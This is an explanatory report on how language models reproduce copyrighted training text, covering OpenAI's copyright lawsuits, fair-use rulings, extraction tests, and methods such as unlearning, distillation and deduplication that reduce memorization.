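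Most of the copied passages were short. According to OpenAI, the longest verbatim copies that the publishers' experts identified were 29 and 43 words long. Twelve of the 14 book passages had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122.

OpenAI adds that no passage amounted to more than 0.017 percent of a book, but that percentage may be wrong. The longest passage was 122 words, which would be 0.017 percent of a book of about 718,000 words, more than twice the length of *A Game of Thrones*. Even so, 122 words is a small part of any novel.

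In a separate study, OpenAI's expert picked 710 of the publishers' articles at random and submitted prompts about them. None of more than 68,000 outputs contained a copied passage. This test is closer to the publishers' concern than a search of all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with news. But finding no cases does not prove that the true rate is zero. If each output had a probability p of containing a copy, the chance of seeing none in 68,000 independent outputs would be

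(1 − p)^68,000.

This probability falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.0044 percent, or one in 23,000. The study therefore makes a higher rate unlikely, but a rate just below that would still be more than 30 times the rate in the conversation logs.

The outputs are also not independent, because many concern the same article. A model that has not memorized an article won't copy it, no matter how often someone asks. If we count articles instead of outputs, zero copied out of 710 is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.4 percent. The five news plaintiffs assert rights in 10.8 million works, so that share would be about 45,000 works.

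The searches also covered only works owned by the plaintiffs. ChatGPT may have copied other newspapers, novels, song lyrics or software in the same conversations, but nobody in these cases had reason to count those copies. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the chatbot copies protected text in general.

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave popular chatbots ordinary writing tasks and looked for runs of at least 50 characters that also appear on the web. For some kinds of task, these runs made up as much as 15 percent of the text, well above the share in human writing on the same tasks. A few answers could be found online in full. Asking the models to be original reduced the average amount of matching text but did not reliably prevent the worst cases.

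Fifty characters is only about ten words, and many of the matches would be stock phrases or facts with a standard wording, so the 15 percent figure is not a rate of infringement. The 0.00012 percent figure, in turn, does not cover all copying. The two differ by a factor of more than 100,000 because the first is the share of text that matches anything on the web, while the second is the share of conversations that contain a longer passage from particular works.

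### From a rate to a number of cases

A low rate can still mean many cases when a service is large. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that the 20 million conversations were 0.5 percent of the logs that OpenAI had kept. If the sample is representative, the number of cases in the whole store is

24 / 0.005 = 4,800.

Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. A count of 24 is compatible with an expected value between about 15 and 36, which corresponds to roughly 3,100 to 7,100 cases.

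The size of the store is a bigger source of uncertainty. If 20 million conversations are 0.5 percent of the store, it holds 4 billion, but Lee also writes that OpenAI had preserved "tens of billions" of logs. The two figures conflict unless they count different things, such as whole conversations and single exchanges. The next table shows what the observed rates would imply for 4 billion and 20 billion conversations.

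| Conversations in the store | Copies of the news plaintiffs' articles | Copies of the 212 books |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4,800 | 2,800 |
| 20 billion | 24,000 | 14,000 |

Each of these cases involves only a few dozen words. A reader who gets 30 words of a news story has little reason to cancel a subscription, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is no substitute for the originals. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI's expert reviewed all 68 alleged cases in both sides' opening reports and judged that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63.

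However, a few dozen words are enough to contain a password or a song's chorus, so a reproduction rate that does little harm to a newspaper may be too high for other kinds of text.

### The dispute over the sample

The news publishers object to the sample itself. They first asked for 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this, reasoning that the other conversations also mattered to fair use because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with the plaintiffs. Judge Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

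The publishers say that about a tenth of the conversations in the sample are substitutes. OpenAI replaced more than a million because it had deleted the originals after the parties chose them, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. Judge Wang called the first version OpenAI delivered, which contained 19 billion redactions, "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions a week before the end of fact-finding, but the publishers say that many names and web domains were still missing and that this hampered their searches.

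The replacements alone probably don't change the counts much. For the 2 million or so missing conversations to double OpenAI's count of 24, they would have had to contain copies about nine times as often as the rest. The redactions could matter more, because a search for exact wording may miss a copied sentence if a redaction tool has removed a name from the middle of it. This would lower both sides' counts.

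A bigger objection is that the sample could not include deleted conversations. The publishers say OpenAI deleted billions of them after the Times sued, including chats that users had removed or started in a temporary mode. People who use a temporary mode may ask for different things from other users, but nobody can now check whether they asked for articles more often.

The publishers want Judge Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat substantial copying as established. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI denies breaking a court order or misstating its ability to search its records. The publishers have put off asking for judgment on ChatGPT's outputs until the court decides this dispute, according to PPC Land.

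The publishers learned from Monaco that OpenAI held a set of 10 million conversations besides the 78 million from Project Giraffe. They say the court ordered OpenAI to produce the 78 million, and OpenAI replied in May 2026 that the publishers had been able to inspect that set for over a year. With the 20 million, these sets total 108 million, the number the book authors' side searched, so that search probably included all three.

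The older conversations would be especially useful if they predate OpenAI's output filter, because they would show how much copying the other layers let through. The redactions leave the filter's starting date unclear. The counts so far do not suggest much more copying in the older sets. If the 24 cases from OpenAI's search are among the 68 that both sides' experts reported from the 108 million conversations, the other 88 million contained 44, or about half as many per million as the set OpenAI searched. But the experts used different methods, so this comparison can't show whether the filter made a difference.

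### Two kinds of test

How often a chatbot copies in everyday use depends on what people ask as well as on what the system does with their requests. If a share s of all conversations contains a request that could bring out a protected passage, and the system copies in a share c of those, the overall rate is

rate = s × c.

A rate of 0.00012 percent in the logs could mean that one conversation in 100,000 contains such a request and the safeguards stop 88 percent of the copies. It could also mean that only one conversation in 800,000 does and the safeguards stop almost none.

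OpenAI argues that people don't use ChatGPT to get copies of old articles. If so, s is very small, and the low rate is due as much to users' habits as to the four layers. If a way of obtaining articles became popular on social media and s rose a hundredfold, the rate would also rise a hundredfold, even if the model didn't change.

Worst-case tests try to measure how much text someone can extract with effort. OpenAI's expert ran such a test on 19 articles, one from each of the plaintiffs' news outlets. More than 9,400 prompts extracted an average of 2.3 percent of each article. That average could reflect a sentence fragment from every article, or nearly half of one article and nothing from the other 18.

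The publishers' experts ran far larger tests, with more than 250 million prompts and some models that the public can't use. OpenAI reports that they got partial copies of less than 2.6 percent of the works, and that these copies contained on average less than 4.4 percent of a work's text. OpenAI compares this with the 16 percent that experts for the authors extracted from Google Books, a service that an appeals court held to be fair use.

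The comparison is fair but limited, because 2.6 percent of the works is still a large number. The three groups of publishers behind these tests own most of the 10.8 million works in the case, so the tests may have brought out parts of well over 200,000 articles. OpenAI tested 710 articles with ordinary prompts and got text from none of them. The models could therefore contain parts of many articles that a typical user would never see.

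The longest continuous book passage that the authors' expert obtained, after more than 5.3 million prompts, was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62 percent of the novel. Results from other products vary much more. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered between 4.0 and 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from four products released in 2025, but most of their experiments recovered 10 percent or less of a book.

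OpenAI says that no ordinary user would think of the techniques in the worst-case tests. This is a good answer to a publisher who claims to be losing readers, because lost sales depend on what many people actually do. The argument is weak when someone's private letter is in the training data, because one determined person is enough to expose it. It also does not settle whether the model contains a work, since that does not depend on how many people ask for it.

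Neither kind of test directly gives c, the share of relevant requests that end in a copy, which is the best measure of how well the safeguards work. OpenAI could estimate c by finding all the conversations in which a user asked for the text of a protected work and counting how many answers supplied it. Developers could publish c in each new model's system card, the report on the model's abilities and risks that usually accompanies its release. Readers could then compare one version with the next, which the court figures don't allow.

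### What the law asks of safeguards

American courts decide whether copying is fair use by weighing four factors, including how much of the work the defendant used and how the use affects the market for it. The safeguards on a chatbot's output can bear on both of these factors, even when the lawsuit is about training.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, but that Anthropic's collection of pirated books was not. The plaintiffs had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their work, and Anthropic had placed software between the model and users to prevent this. Alsup said the case would have been different if infringing text had reached users.

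Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The plaintiffs' expert could not get the Llama models to produce more than about 50 words of any of their books, even with prompts designed to extract them, so Chhabria saw no threat to sales from copied text. This finding depended on which books were in the case. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized less than 0.4 percent of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* but almost all of *1984*. The owner of the rights to *1984* could have brought much stronger evidence.

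Chhabria also suggested that AI-generated books could harm authors by flooding the market, even if they copy no sentences. The authors suing OpenAI rely heavily on this idea in their *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026). They also claim that the models reproduce their books to users, but nearly all of that passage is redacted in the public version. OpenAI replies that copyright does not protect anyone from competition by new works. If Judge Stein sides with the authors on this point, refusals and filters will not help OpenAI much, because they block copied wording but don't stop the model from writing competing books.

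The US Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (pre-publication version, May 2025) that copying whole works for training may count less heavily against a developer who effectively limits the model's ability to output protected material. The report is advisory, and judges can disagree with it. It also does not specify how often safeguards can fail and still count as effective, which OpenAI and the publishers would need to know.

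Safeguards against memorized text also don't cover everything a chatbot can copy. ChatGPT can fetch a web page and repeat parts of it in an answer, whether or not the model was trained on that page. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked in October to file a brief that regards OpenAI's training as probably fair use, but not its fetching and reproducing of pages.

On 4 December 2026, an appeals court revived a related suit against OpenAI by two media companies over the removal of copyright notices from their articles (Weld, 2026, *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*). The claim concerns what OpenAI did to the articles before training, so low copying rates in conversations may not be much of a defence.

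The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers who sign it promise "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces protected training text, and promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms of service. The code sets no maximum rate of reproduction. Signatories must take these measures both for their own products and for models they supply to other companies, which is hard to do with a filter alone because those companies may not use it.

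GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. In November 2025, a Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for those answers. It also held that the memorized lyrics were copies inside the model. On that view, a perfect output filter would stop the infringing answers but leave infringing copies in the weights, so OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics from the model or obtain a licence. OpenAI has appealed.

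Lemley and Cooper propose a test in which whether a work in a model counts as a copy depends on how easily someone can extract it. The nine songs would presumably count, since simple requests were enough. The case for counting a passage that appears only after millions of attempts would be much weaker. A court that adopted the test would still have to decide whose effort to measure. A book that is nearly impossible to extract from the public chatbot may be easy to extract after a customer has fine-tuned the model, or when someone with the weights runs it without a filter.

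## Removing memorized text from a trained model

If memorized lyrics are copies inside a model, as the Munich court held, a developer without a licence has to remove them from the weights. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation may also require removal, because it gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine learning researchers often assume that this right covers trained models, but lawyers still dispute it. Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on the chosen data.

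### The retrained model as a reference

Researchers call the data to be removed the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set. The surest way to unlearn the forget set is to train a new model on only the retain set. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this retrained model as its standard. An unlearned model should score about the same as the retrained one on any test.

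Retraining discards the old model and costs about as much as the original training. A developer could save up deletion requests and handle many in one run, but the law limits how long it can wait. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives businesses 45 days to answer a request, extendable to 90 in total. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that two training runs on the same data can produce models that answer differently, partly because the order of the examples is random. A retrained model is therefore a somewhat imprecise reference for judging other removal methods.

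Some methods guarantee removal with less retraining, but the developer has to build the model with removable parts from the start. For existing models, most researchers adjust the weights and test whether the result resembles a model retrained without the text.

### Running the training backwards

Pretraining raises the probability of each passage in the data. Gradient ascent reverses this for the forget set. For a passage x, to which the model gives the probability p(x), it adjusts the weights to reduce

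L = log p(x).

This loss has no lower limit. It keeps falling as the passage's probability drops from 0.61 to one in a million and then to one in a trillion, so the algorithm never reaches an endpoint.

Gradient ascent makes this worse by making the largest adjustments to tokens that the model has already stopped predicting. A language model computes a raw score for every token and then converts the scores into probabilities. If a memorized token has probability q, gradient ascent lowers its score in proportion to 1 − q. This factor is only 0.01 when the token's probability is 0.99, but it rises to 0.999 once the probability has fallen to 0.001.

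Continuing to train a model to make memorized text less likely damages its general ability, because the same weights also produce other text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. In their tests, the model briefly became more like one retrained without the memorized text, then became less like it and wrote gibberish.

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), is the DPO loss without a preferred answer. With p₀(x) for the starting model's probability and β for a constant that the developer chooses, it reduces

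L = (2/β) log(1 + [p(x)/p₀(x)]^β).

This loss cannot fall below zero. It also pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the force by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r = p(x)/p₀(x).

At the start, r and w are both 1. With β = 0.1, the value used in *MUSE*, w falls to 0.67 when the passage has become a thousand times less likely, and to 0.18 when it has become ten billion times less likely. NPO therefore weakens as the passage becomes less likely. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

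NPO was tested on TOFU, a set of biographies of 200 invented authors. Earlier methods struggled to unlearn a tenth of the biographies without ruining the model, while NPO gave reasonable results for half of them or more. That success depended on a second term in the loss, which trains the model on the retain set as usual. Neither gradient ascent nor NPO protects other text by itself, and the extra term protects only abilities that the retain set exercises.

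### The Harry Potter experiment

Eldan and Russinovich (2023) made the first well-known attempt to remove a famous work from a language model. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, they trained a Llama 2 model on plausible substitutes for what it had learned about the books. Afterwards, the model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and listed his two best friends as a talking cat and a dragon. When it had to continue a sentence about where Ron and Hermione went, it wrote that they went to the park to play basketball.

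*Who's Harry Potter?* described its own method as approximate, and a reply called *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argued that removing the books was harder than reported. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), a survey of unlearning, gives examples of side effects in which the altered model denied that J.K. Rowling had written the series, or that a series called "Harry Potter" existed. These errors matter because an author who wants a chatbot to stop reciting her novel would probably still want it to credit her with writing it.

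### Six tests in one benchmark

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion parameters. They measured whether a model still recited the removed text, whether it could answer questions about it, and whether an outsider could tell that the text had been in the training data. They also measured how much the model still knew about the text it was supposed to keep, and how well the methods worked for larger removals and several removals in a row.

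In one set of tests, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on BBC news articles published after the model's release, then tried to remove some of those articles from the fine-tuned model. The retrained model used as the reference here is Llama 2 fine-tuned only on the articles to be kept, so it took little compute to produce. All scores for recitation and knowledge run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Recitation of removed articles | Knowledge of removed articles | Privacy leakage (ideal: 0) | Knowledge of kept articles |
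|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on kept articles | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO, plus training on kept articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO, held close to the old model on kept articles | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
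| *Who's Harry Potter?* method | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

None of these methods matches the retrained model's row, as a good method would. The retrained model scores 20.8 for recitation although it never saw the articles, because the measure also counts words that any writer might use in the same order. A score of zero therefore means that the model doesn't produce even ordinary wording. Gradient ascent and NPO reached zero by removing the model's ability to answer questions about anything in the test, including the articles it was meant to retain.

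The privacy column compares how easily the model predicts the removed articles with how easily it predicts unseen ones. A large negative number means that the removed articles are still unusually easy to predict, and a large positive number means that they are unusually hard. Either result can reveal that a text was in the training data, which would matter to someone whose medical record a company had unlearned. Plain gradient ascent came closest to zero, but it left the model useless.

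NPO combined with training on the kept articles is the most promising method for copyright. It almost eliminated recitation but left most of the model's knowledge of the removed articles in place. This is acceptable for copyright, which does not protect facts, but would be a failure for a person who wants private facts forgotten. The model also lost about a quarter of the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

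On the Harry Potter books, unlearning similarly reduced recitation much more than knowledge. A version of the *Who's Harry Potter?* method cut the recitation score from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the retrained model's 14.3. The score for knowledge of the books fell only from 59.4 to 55.7, far above the retrained model's 28.9.

When Lee, Huang and colleagues enlarged the set of articles to remove from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, the models retained less of what they were meant to keep. When they split the larger set into four successive requests, the model also tended to get worse with each one. Both sets are small compared with the amount of text at issue in the copyright lawsuits. The 10.8 million works in the New York case would total 5.4 billion tokens at only 500 tokens each.

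These results date from 2024, and later methods may do better. But the models had learned the articles and books in a short round of fine-tuning, and a passage that appeared hundreds of times in the pretraining data could be harder to remove.

### Text that comes back

*MUSE* does not test what happens when a customer trains an unlearned model further. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that a small amount of further training on harmless, loosely related text could reverse the effects of unlearning, and models again produced passages of Harry Potter word for word. They conclude that current methods only suppress the text. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning instruction-tuned models on other authors' novels had a similar effect, although nobody had tried to make those models unlearn the books.

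The harmless text could in principle have taught the model some of the missing material, since it was about the same subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that a shared subject plays a limited role in relearning and that the sentence structure of the forget set matters more. If the examples to be forgotten all follow the same rigid pattern, further training on text with that pattern can bring their content back. Varying the structure of the forget set made the unlearning faster and more durable, and did less harm to the model's other abilities.

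This is a useful improvement for facts, which a developer can phrase in many ways. It is less clear how it would work for a novel, where the goal is to remove the exact wording. A developer would presumably have to make the model unlearn rewritten versions too, which could remove knowledge of the plot that nobody objected to.

### Unlearning, then distilling

Unlearning usually aims to match the answers of a model retrained without the unwanted data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) showed that a model can match those answers almost perfectly and still retain what it was supposed to lose.

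Researchers trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. The second model served as the reference for what retraining without Korean would produce. They then trained the first model to imitate the second model's predictions on both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable. But when they trained both models on Korean, the first learned it much faster. Traces of Korean had evidently survived in its weights, although its outputs no longer showed them. An experiment with multiplication and division showed the same pattern.

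By contrast, a model that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the English-only model was then about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model was. Training one model to copy another's predictions is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The student model learns to reproduce the teacher's behavior without copying its weights or any unused knowledge stored in them.

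This suggests a remedy. The developer first suppresses the unwanted material with an ordinary unlearning method, then distils the suppressed model into a fresh one. To save computing power, Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model instead of from random weights:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise.

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both equal to 1 the student starts from scratch. (This β scales the noise and is unrelated to the β in NPO.) Distillation then repairs the damage by training the student on the suppressed model's predictions. A larger α made the unwanted ability harder to relearn but required more repair.

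At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the compute. It also required labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. Needing fewer labels may matter more than using less compute, because a developer often cannot find every copy of a work. But 60 to 80 percent of the compute needed to train a leading model is still far too much for one author's request. The method makes most sense for a company that already plans to distil its model.

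The strongest results come from models with about 100 million parameters. On Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google, the method made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88 percent. Some rival methods had a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect they did too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining used.

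All of these tests removed abilities or bodies of knowledge, not memorized passages. The same reasoning should apply to passages, because a student has little chance to learn text that the teacher never reproduces. But the student will learn whatever the first step failed to suppress. If the unlearned teacher still predicts parts of a novel when the distillation data contains them, the student can learn those parts.

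### Finding the weights used for recitation

All the methods described so far start from a list of things to forget. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, looked for a way to reduce recitation in general.

The method relies on curvature, which describes how sharply a model's prediction error rises after a small change to its weights in a particular direction. For a single memorized passage, curvature is very high in some directions, because a small change is enough to stop the model from reproducing the passage accurately. But each passage depends on different directions, so the curvature in these directions is low when averaged over thousands of passages. Directions that support grammar have a high average curvature because they matter moderately to nearly every text.

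Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest, so its average is 0.01. Another direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1. Removing the directions with the lowest averages should therefore damage recitation more than general ability.

To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 7B. For each table of weights W that they studied, they recorded the signals going in and the error signals coming back during training. They extracted the main patterns from each, which gave input patterns v₁, v₂, … with strengths μ₁, μ₂, … and output patterns u₁, u₂, … with strengths λ₁, λ₂, …. The table can then be written as a sum of components, one for each pair of patterns:

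W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ.

The number Cᵢⱼ is the size of a component, and the product λᵢμⱼ estimates its average curvature. The researchers kept components in order of decreasing curvature until these made up 60 percent of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this in only three of the model's 32 layers.

They tested the edit on passages and historical quotations that the original model could recite, so the starting figure of 99.9 percent does not measure how much of its training data the model had memorized. They compared it with Balanced Subnet, which uses a list of memorized passages to learn which weights to switch off, and with a simpler edit that keeps the largest components of a weight table without measuring curvature. The last column gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

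| Version of OLMo 2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Largest components kept | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Highest curvature kept | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

Balanced Subnet had trained on other passages from the collection used in the first column, but not on any quotations. It nearly eliminated recitation of the passages but left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit reduced recitation of both. The simpler edit did about as well as the curvature edit on this model but clearly worse on a 1-billion-parameter version, where 39.6 percent of the quotations survived, compared with 27.7 percent after the curvature edit.

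Losing the quotations is a success only if the developer wants them removed. They are famous remarks by historical figures, which users often want word for word, so Balanced Subnet's failure to remove them could also count as precision. The curvature edit does not distinguish a protected novel from the Gettysburg Address, because both rely on weights that few other texts use.

Some other abilities rely on such weights. The edited model kept only 74 to 86 percent of its original scores when it had to recall facts from its own weights, and 66 to 74 percent in mathematics. In one word problem about sheep, it set out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It kept 93 to 99 percent of its scores when the answer to a question was in a text supplied with it, and 95 to 106 percent in logical reasoning.

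The edit harmed the model's recall of rare facts most. Its accuracy in naming the heads of companies fell by 78 percent, while its knowledge of countries' largest cities hardly changed. Like a memorized passage, a fact that appears in few documents relies on weights that few other texts depend on. The edit also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text, which means that the model gave each correct token about 17 percent less probability on average.

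Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memorized text completely, and expect that further training could bring some of it back. In a stress test with altered prompts, the average exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. That is still short, and earlier unlearning methods had done worse on similar tests.

### After the data is gone

Bogen and colleagues argue that even retraining a model without the disputed data does not guarantee that its outputs will never resemble what was removed. Their clearest example is CommonCanvas, an image generator that can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse although it was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, some of them probably from Disney theme parks.

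A model can also produce an output by combining what it learned from other data. It might guess someone's health from facts in the prompt and what it learned about similar people, even after the developer has deleted all of that person's data. Or a user can supply the missing information, and the model can then reason about it as though it had never been removed.

A model may well produce a short phrase or a plausible phone number it has never seen, but it will not write the next page of an unseen novel by chance, as Cooper and colleagues showed by testing models on a novel newer than the models. For long passages, the main danger is that another copy stays in the training data, perhaps in a review, a fan site or a pirated edition. Bogen and colleagues stress that finding all such copies is hard, and that it is often unclear what should count as a copy.

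Deletion can also conflict with blocking. An output filter needs an index of the text it blocks, so a company that erases every copy it can find of a private letter can no longer check whether its chatbot is repeating the letter from a copy it missed. Bogen and colleagues therefore want courts and regulators to decide in each field whether they need removal, suppression or both, and to judge developers by reasonable efforts instead of perfect results.

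Unlearning one work at a time is usually a form of patching. If the method only suppresses the work, the memorized text stays in the model, just as it does with a refusal. Unlike an output filter, unlearning changes the weights, so its effect remains when a developer publishes the model, although further training may undo it. Retraining without the work, or distilling a model that no longer recites it, can remove the text. But someone still has to name the work, and the process has to be repeated for each new request. Success with one work also may not carry over to others, as the quotations that survived Balanced Subnet show. The curvature edit needs no list of works, but it removes wanted quotations, rare facts and some arithmetic ability along with the text that people object to.

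## Changing the training data and the training objective

Unlearning starts from a model that has already memorized the text. Before training a model, a developer can try to prevent memorization by changing the training data or the objective used to adjust the weights. A model can't reproduce a passage from memory if it never memorized it, so this protection lasts even if customers fine-tune the model or the developer publishes the weights.

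### Removing repeated passages

Models memorize repeated passages most, so one remedy is to delete the extra copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found many duplicates in four widely used datasets. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times in C4, a large collection of web pages, even though its creators had already tried to remove duplicates.

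Lee, Ippolito and colleagues wrote two tools. One finds every run of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once and deletes the extra copies. Comparing each passage with every other would take far too long, so the tool sorts all positions in the dataset alphabetically by the text that follows them, which puts repeated passages next to each other. The other tool finds whole documents that are nearly the same, such as a news article that two sites published under different headers. It cuts each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and estimates

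J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of runs that documents A and B share, divided by the number that occur in either. If J is high enough, a slower comparison checks whether the two documents really match.

The exact-match tool flagged 7.2 percent of the tokens in C4 and 19.4 percent of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original C4 and another on each cleaned version, and had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. In the original model's output, 1.9 percent of the tokens were part of a copied run of at least 50 tokens. Removing near-identical documents reduced this to 0.19 percent, and removing repeated runs instead reduced it to 0.14 percent. The cleaned data did not make the models worse at predicting text overall. Because there was less of it, it also lowered the cost of training, which few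 other measures against memorization do.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) explain in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* why deleting copies has such a large effect. A passage that occurs ten times in the training data appears in a model's output about 1,000 times as often as a passage that occurs once. If the same pattern holds in between, this frequency grows with the cube of the number of copies, so halving the copies cuts it to an eighth. Extra passes over the training data also increase reproduction; in one of their models, doubling the passes roughly tripled the amount of training text in the output.

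Models still copied some training data after deduplication. When Lee, Ippolito and colleagues supplied the openings of passages that had been duplicated in the original C4, even the models trained on deduplicated data completed them more often than unique passages. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the deduplication tools missed some copies. A method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes can't catch everything, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a duplicate.

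Deleting repeated text can also do harm. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues point out that credits to authors often recur across documents, so a tool might delete a credit and leave the passage it belongs to. Deleting repeats also misses sensitive data that occurs only once, such as a password or medical record. The researchers say such data should never be in the training set.

### Near-copies that deduplication misses

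Much of the repetition on the web is inexact. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much a near-copy contributes to memorization. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens, made altered copies of each, mixed both into other data, and continued training four small models on the mixture. Then they tested how well they could tell from a model's predictions which passages it had trained on. They repeated this with exact copies so that they could express the effect of a near-copy as a fraction ρ of the effect of an exact one.

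| Alteration to the 100-token passage | ρ |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Whole passage paraphrased by another model | 0.13–0.34 |

Ten copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced thus have about the effect of six exact copies. The copies in the first row are the biggest problem for deduplication. They normally share no run longer than 20 tokens with the original, so a tool that looks for 50-token matches would miss them all, yet each has more than four-fifths of the effect of an exact copy. Shilov and colleagues call this kind of memorization mosaic memory, because the model pieces a passage together from overlapping fragments. Paraphrases have much less effect, and that effect seems to come mostly from the words they share with the original.

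Shilov and colleagues also searched for near-copies in SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had removed near-identical documents, which cut the source data by about half, but more than 700,000 sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times each. The researchers took 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies and estimated that each also had about 4,000 close variants. Many came from templates, such as the Wikipedia articles on French communes, which differ in little more than the place name.

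Deleting every variant that shares a 50-token run with the original would still leave about 2,500 within 20 edits of it. At that distance ρ is above 0.3, so if their effects add up, the remaining variants have the effect of at least 750 exact copies. This estimate is rough because the experiments used far fewer copies of each passage. The sequences are also not typical, since the researchers chose them for being heavily repeated, but near-copies also occur beyond these sequences. In an earlier paper, *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), the same group found that almost 30 percent of the duplicated sequences in the Pile had at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens changed.

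Deleting shorter matches, such as those of 20 tokens, would catch more variants, but it would also cut sentences from the middle of useful documents and remove quotations that people want a model to know.

### Planting texts to see what a model remembers

Studies of existing models can't easily separate the effect of repetition from other causes of reproduction, such as simple wording. To isolate the effect of repetition, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models on data into which they had inserted passages from books, invented biographies, test questions and other texts. They first removed documents that already contained these texts, then decided at random whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each has a counterpart trained without the inserted texts.

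The same number of copies led to less memorization in the larger dataset. Memorization therefore depends on how often a text occurs relative to everything else, and a developer can dilute sensitive text by adding other data, as long as that data doesn't contain more copies of it. The Hubble researchers controlled the number of copies, whereas a company that collects five times as many web pages will probably also collect more copies of a famous novel. Companies also tend to train larger models when they have more data, and in these experiments the 8-billion-parameter models memorized more than the smaller ones.

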